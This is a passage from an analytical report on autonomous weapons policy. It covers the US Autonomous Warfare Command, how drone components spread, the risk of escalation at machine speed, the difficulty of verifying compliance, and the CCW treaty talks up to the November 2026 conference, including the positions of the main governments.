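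With these kits, a pilot still chooses the target. Russia's V2U can reportedly choose its own targets, so it is better evidence for the arms race that Altmann and Sauer feared. But there is little sign yet that either army has dropped human approval as a general policy.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, but it does not exist yet. A preparatory team called Project Agincourt has a year to organise it, and a memo of 30 November sets the command's first operations for 1 October 2027, according to Vincent. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law.

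The armed services are also reorganising. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each would set up its own component of the command. The Army's leadership had already ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. Myers (2026) explained in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are to come from a budget bill that may not pass.

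Despite its name, the command is mainly about cheap drones in large numbers. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange". An army loses that exchange when, for instance, it fires a $4 million Patriot missile at a $35,000 attack drone. The mission does not mention removing human approval.

Hegseth's stated reason was that the experience of Ukraine showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. He did not claim that Russia or China had let machines decide and that America must do the same. The announcement is therefore good evidence that countries are racing to produce these weapons, but weak evidence that they are racing to remove people from decisions.

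It could still make a later treaty harder to agree on. Hegseth wants career paths for "autonomous warfighters", and officers whose promotions depend on these weapons will have reasons to defend them. Rival governments may also react to the command's name rather than its stated mission.

### Spread through civilian parts and software

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to process. A self-guiding drone needs a frame, motors, a camera, a small computer and software. Shops sell all the hardware for civilian use, and much of the software is free. The Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb used ArduPilot, an autopilot program that hobbyists began writing in 2007.

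According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U's computer is a Chinese board with a processor from Nvidia's Jetson line, which is sold for robots and cameras. Russia obtained the processors despite American export restrictions. Governments could restrict such parts more tightly, but the same processor can be used in a farm robot to detect weeds or in a drone to detect trucks.

Finished weapons spread as well. Israel sold the radar-hunting Harpy to China in the 1990s, and a Chinese company later exhibited a weapon that looked much like it. Companies in at least seven countries (Ukraine, Russia, Israel, Turkey, the United States, Germany and China) now make drones or loitering munitions that can guide themselves to a target.

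Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that some autonomous weapons are "easy to purchase or even to create", including for criminal groups. Prices support her claim, since a drone costs about $550 and a guidance kit about $1,500. A buyer with $100,000 could get nearly 50 self-guiding drones without explosives at those prices, though an armed group would probably pay more than an army does.

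Armed groups use drones. In August 2025, dissidents from Colombia's former FARC guerrillas used one to attack a police helicopter, and 13 police officers died. In Sudan, where the army is fighting a paramilitary force, drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in 2026, according to UN figures cited by NPR. People generally steer these drones or set their destination before launch, and it is unclear whether any armed group without a state behind it has used a drone that selected its own target.

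One reason may be that armed groups have not needed autonomy. A volunteer pilot costs little, and if the enemy jams the radio link, the group can control its drones through optical fibre instead, as Tuareg rebels in northern Mali reportedly did in 2025. Autonomy would help most if a few people wanted to launch many drones at once, or to find one particular person.

The early warnings were right that the parts would spread easily, but armed groups have so far used those parts mostly to build weapons that people control.

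### Escalation at machine speed

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two online booksellers were each offering a textbook about flies for more than a million dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Neither rule was unreasonable alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened.

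Patrol drones could interact in the same way:

drones involved after *n* exchanges = drones at the start × (growth per exchange)ⁿ

A skirmish that starts with 10 drones and grows by 27% with each exchange involves about 26 drones after four exchanges. If each exchange takes a day, generals have time to telephone each other. If each takes 20 seconds, the skirmish involves more than 100 drones in under three and a half minutes. If the skirmish instead shrinks by 10% with each exchange, it dies out. An army could therefore program its drones to respond with slightly less force than they meet, but it may worry that a rival would exploit this.

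Altmann and Sauer were most concerned about two swarms facing each other at close range during a crisis. Each army would fear losing its swarm to a surprise attack, so it would program the drones to shoot at the first sign of one. That sign could be false, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, and nobody could test the two swarms together beforehand. They added that swarms able to find missile launchers or submarines might make a nuclear power fear losing its deterrent and so give it a reason to use nuclear weapons early.

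In September 1983, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, and reported a false alarm. He had minutes to think, which he would not have had with a swarm.

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices fell by hundreds of points in minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. The fall stopped after an exchange's software halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. Two hostile armies have no shared authority that could impose a pause on both.

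There is no documented case of armed forces escalating a conflict at machine speed. The evidence for the risk comes from markets, accidents with single systems, and games. In a 2020 wargame at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. But players invented the machines' behaviour, so the game shows how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

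Recent crises involving drones unfolded slowly enough for people to decide how to respond. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with large numbers of drones for the first time. The fighting grew over four days and ended in a ceasefire, with leaders making decisions throughout. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO pilots shot some of them down, and Poland asked its allies for consultations instead of striking back. Because people controlled the responses, neither crisis tested whether automated responses would cause escalation.

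### How anyone could check compliance

A treaty that required human approval for attacks would be difficult to verify. Two drones may have the same motors, camera, processor and explosive but differ in whether their software requires an operator's approval to attack. Inspectors could count missile silos under Cold War nuclear treaties, but counting drones would not show which ones need approval. Even inspecting the code would prove little if the army could install a different version an hour later.

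Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud therefore proposed checking attacks instead of weapons, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). An army would record what the operator saw, when he or she approved the attack and what the weapon did. Because the record might reveal military secrets, the army would keep it and give the treaty's organisation only a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record. If somebody later disputed the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and inspectors could confirm that it matched the code.

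The method makes it hard to invent a record afterwards, but an army could still fake the approval at the time by having software press the button, or leave an attack out of the logs. An omission would be suspected if inspectors found wreckage from an attack that matched no lodged code, so the logs work best with inspections after incidents.

A treaty could also limit which kinds of target autonomous weapons may attack. If it banned those that attack people, a seeker that responds only to radar signals would clearly be permitted, and inspectors could confirm this by examining the hardware. They would learn less from a camera, because the same one can find a tank or a soldier. A soldier's death would not prove a violation either, since a pilot might have steered the drone, a possibility raised in the argument over the Kargu-2 in Libya.

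Inspecting weapons after incidents seems feasible, because enemies already examine each other's. Ukrainian intelligence took apart captured V2U drones and published what it found. An armed force that uses thousands of drones must expect some to land intact. But their software may be encrypted or designed to erase itself. A state accused on its enemy's evidence will also call that evidence propaganda, so findings from a neutral laboratory would be more convincing.

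### Whether a rule can hold without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty reply that many rules of war bind armies without inspection. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and no army has fielded the weapons it bans. Such a rule becomes part of military manuals and training, companies lose customers for the banned product, and an engineer told to build it has a reason to refuse or to tell a journalist.

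The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is the strongest evidence against relying on a treaty without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history, because Soviet leaders thought the weapons valuable and expected not to be caught. Governments could think the same about autonomous drones, whereas blinding lasers, which are also banned by a treaty without inspectors, had little military value.

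In the model of two rivals, a norm increases the penalty for being the only government to drop approval. With a penalty of 25 points, a government does better to cheat once it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the other is cheating. Raising the penalty to 40 points raises that threshold to 50 per cent. If nobody objects and the penalty falls to zero, each government drops approval even when it trusts the other completely. A norm therefore reduces how much verification a treaty needs, but the agreement still fails if suspicion is high enough.

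### Twelve years of talks

The CCW held its first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and held more in 2015 and 2016. At a conference in December 2016, most governments wanted to create a formal group of experts. Russia thought this was premature because states did not agree on what an autonomous weapon was, but it did not block the decision. CCW's *Final report* (2025) traces the present expert group to that conference.

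In 2018 the group agreed on ten possible guiding principles, and in 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for their use. Under one of them, governments that develop or acquire such weapons should consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them. The principles are not legally binding, and none deals with escalation.

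The talks then slowed. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021, and in 2022 Russia's objections to the agenda forced the experts to meet informally. From 2024 their task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair called this task "Nothing less, but also nothing more" when opening their last session in 2026, according to a transcript from the UN (2026). The women's peace organisation WILPF reported that Belgium's delegation had complained at an earlier session that "this bubble we have built" had to produce something that affected the real world.

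They did produce a text, and the ICRC judged that it captured much of the discussions and reflected points on which states had come closer together.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, has meanwhile passed resolutions on the subject every year from 2023 to 2025.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Among those against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India |
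| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, North Korea |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |

The resolutions show broad support for action, but they provided only for reports, consultations and further work. Voting for one did not commit a government to a treaty. The largest change in voting was by the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025.

### The conference of November 2026

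The CCW's parties hold a review conference about every five years. Supporters of a treaty hoped that the seventh, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would start negotiations. By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Sixty-six of them were CCW parties, a bare majority of the 128. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party's objection can prevent negotiations from starting.

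On the first day, Russia objected to the conference's agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak and that the conference never formally adopted an agenda. Delegates met informally all week. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, while the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document.

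Negotiators announced a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and then report back. The decision does not state whether the instrument will be binding. Rauf said that states had avoided the word "negotiate", and had dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted.

Switzerland's Julien Thöni, who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The decision is progress, because the experts' task now covers an instrument itself rather than only its elements. But any party can block the result in 2028 as easily as in 2026, and the decision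 gives Russia and the United States no new reason to agree.

### What the main governments want

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the American government gave its reasons. The government argued that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed. It also pointed out that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it. It said no one had shown that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, and maintained that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians".

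The argument about speed is reasonable, given that the CCW took five years to move from informal talks to eleven principles. But a non-binding document does little to restrain a race between rivals. A government that would stop requiring human approval on suspicion alone needs to know what the other side will do, and a promise the other side can revise at any time gives it little assurance.

Russia makes a similar argument based on existing law. In a 2024 working paper that Jurist cites, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Such a balance could in principle include some limits, but at the conference Russia tried to prevent negotiations over any limits.

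China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper divided such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Under its definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that can be switched off after launch would therefore be acceptable, so China could sign a treaty on these terms without giving up any weapon it is known to have.

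European governments are divided. CCW's *Working paper* (2025) lists France and Germany, but not Britain, Ukraine, Poland or the Baltic states, among the states that called the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiation. Stop Killer Robots counted 46 such states that November. Countries that are fighting Russia, or expect to, have the most to fear from a limit that Russia might ignore.

*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that, at the conference, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

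| Government | Preferred result | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No new binding rules | Existing law is enough, and defence interests count too |
| United States | Non-binding document after five more years | Easier to update, and autonomy may protect civilians |
| China | Ban on a narrowly defined class | A banned weapon must meet all five criteria |
| France | Document with binding and non-binding parts | Accepts the experts' text as a basis |
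| Germany | "International instrument" | Accepts the experts' text as a basis |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Israel | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats | Not reported |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Binding protocol | Existing law was not written for machines that choose targets |

The number of countries counted as supporting a treaty depends on the question asked. Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that 130 countries support a binding instrument, but during the conference it counted 98 that supported one or were open to negotiating one. Some of the firmest supporters made concessions at the end, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they had feared leaving with nothing.

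### A treaty outside the CCW

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and others did over landmines. Rauf thinks some are increasingly prepared to do so if the next two years produce nothing. Supporters could also take a treaty to the UN General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3.

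A treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States would probably stay out, so it would do little to slow a race between them. It could do more to limit spread, because some drone makers are in countries that might join and could refuse to export weapons that attack people without approval. It could not stop anyone from buying a camera and a processor, but an armed group would find a tested weapon more useful than unassembled parts.

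Escalation is a danger mainly between rivals, so a treaty they didn't join would do little to prevent it. Rivals could make narrower agreements with each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though the statement was not binding and included no way to verify compliance.

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised that their warships would keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks on each other. Similar rules for drones could set minimum distances between patrols or forbid automatic return fire outside a war. Neither side would need to inspect the other's software, because each could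 see how close the other's drones came and whether they fired.
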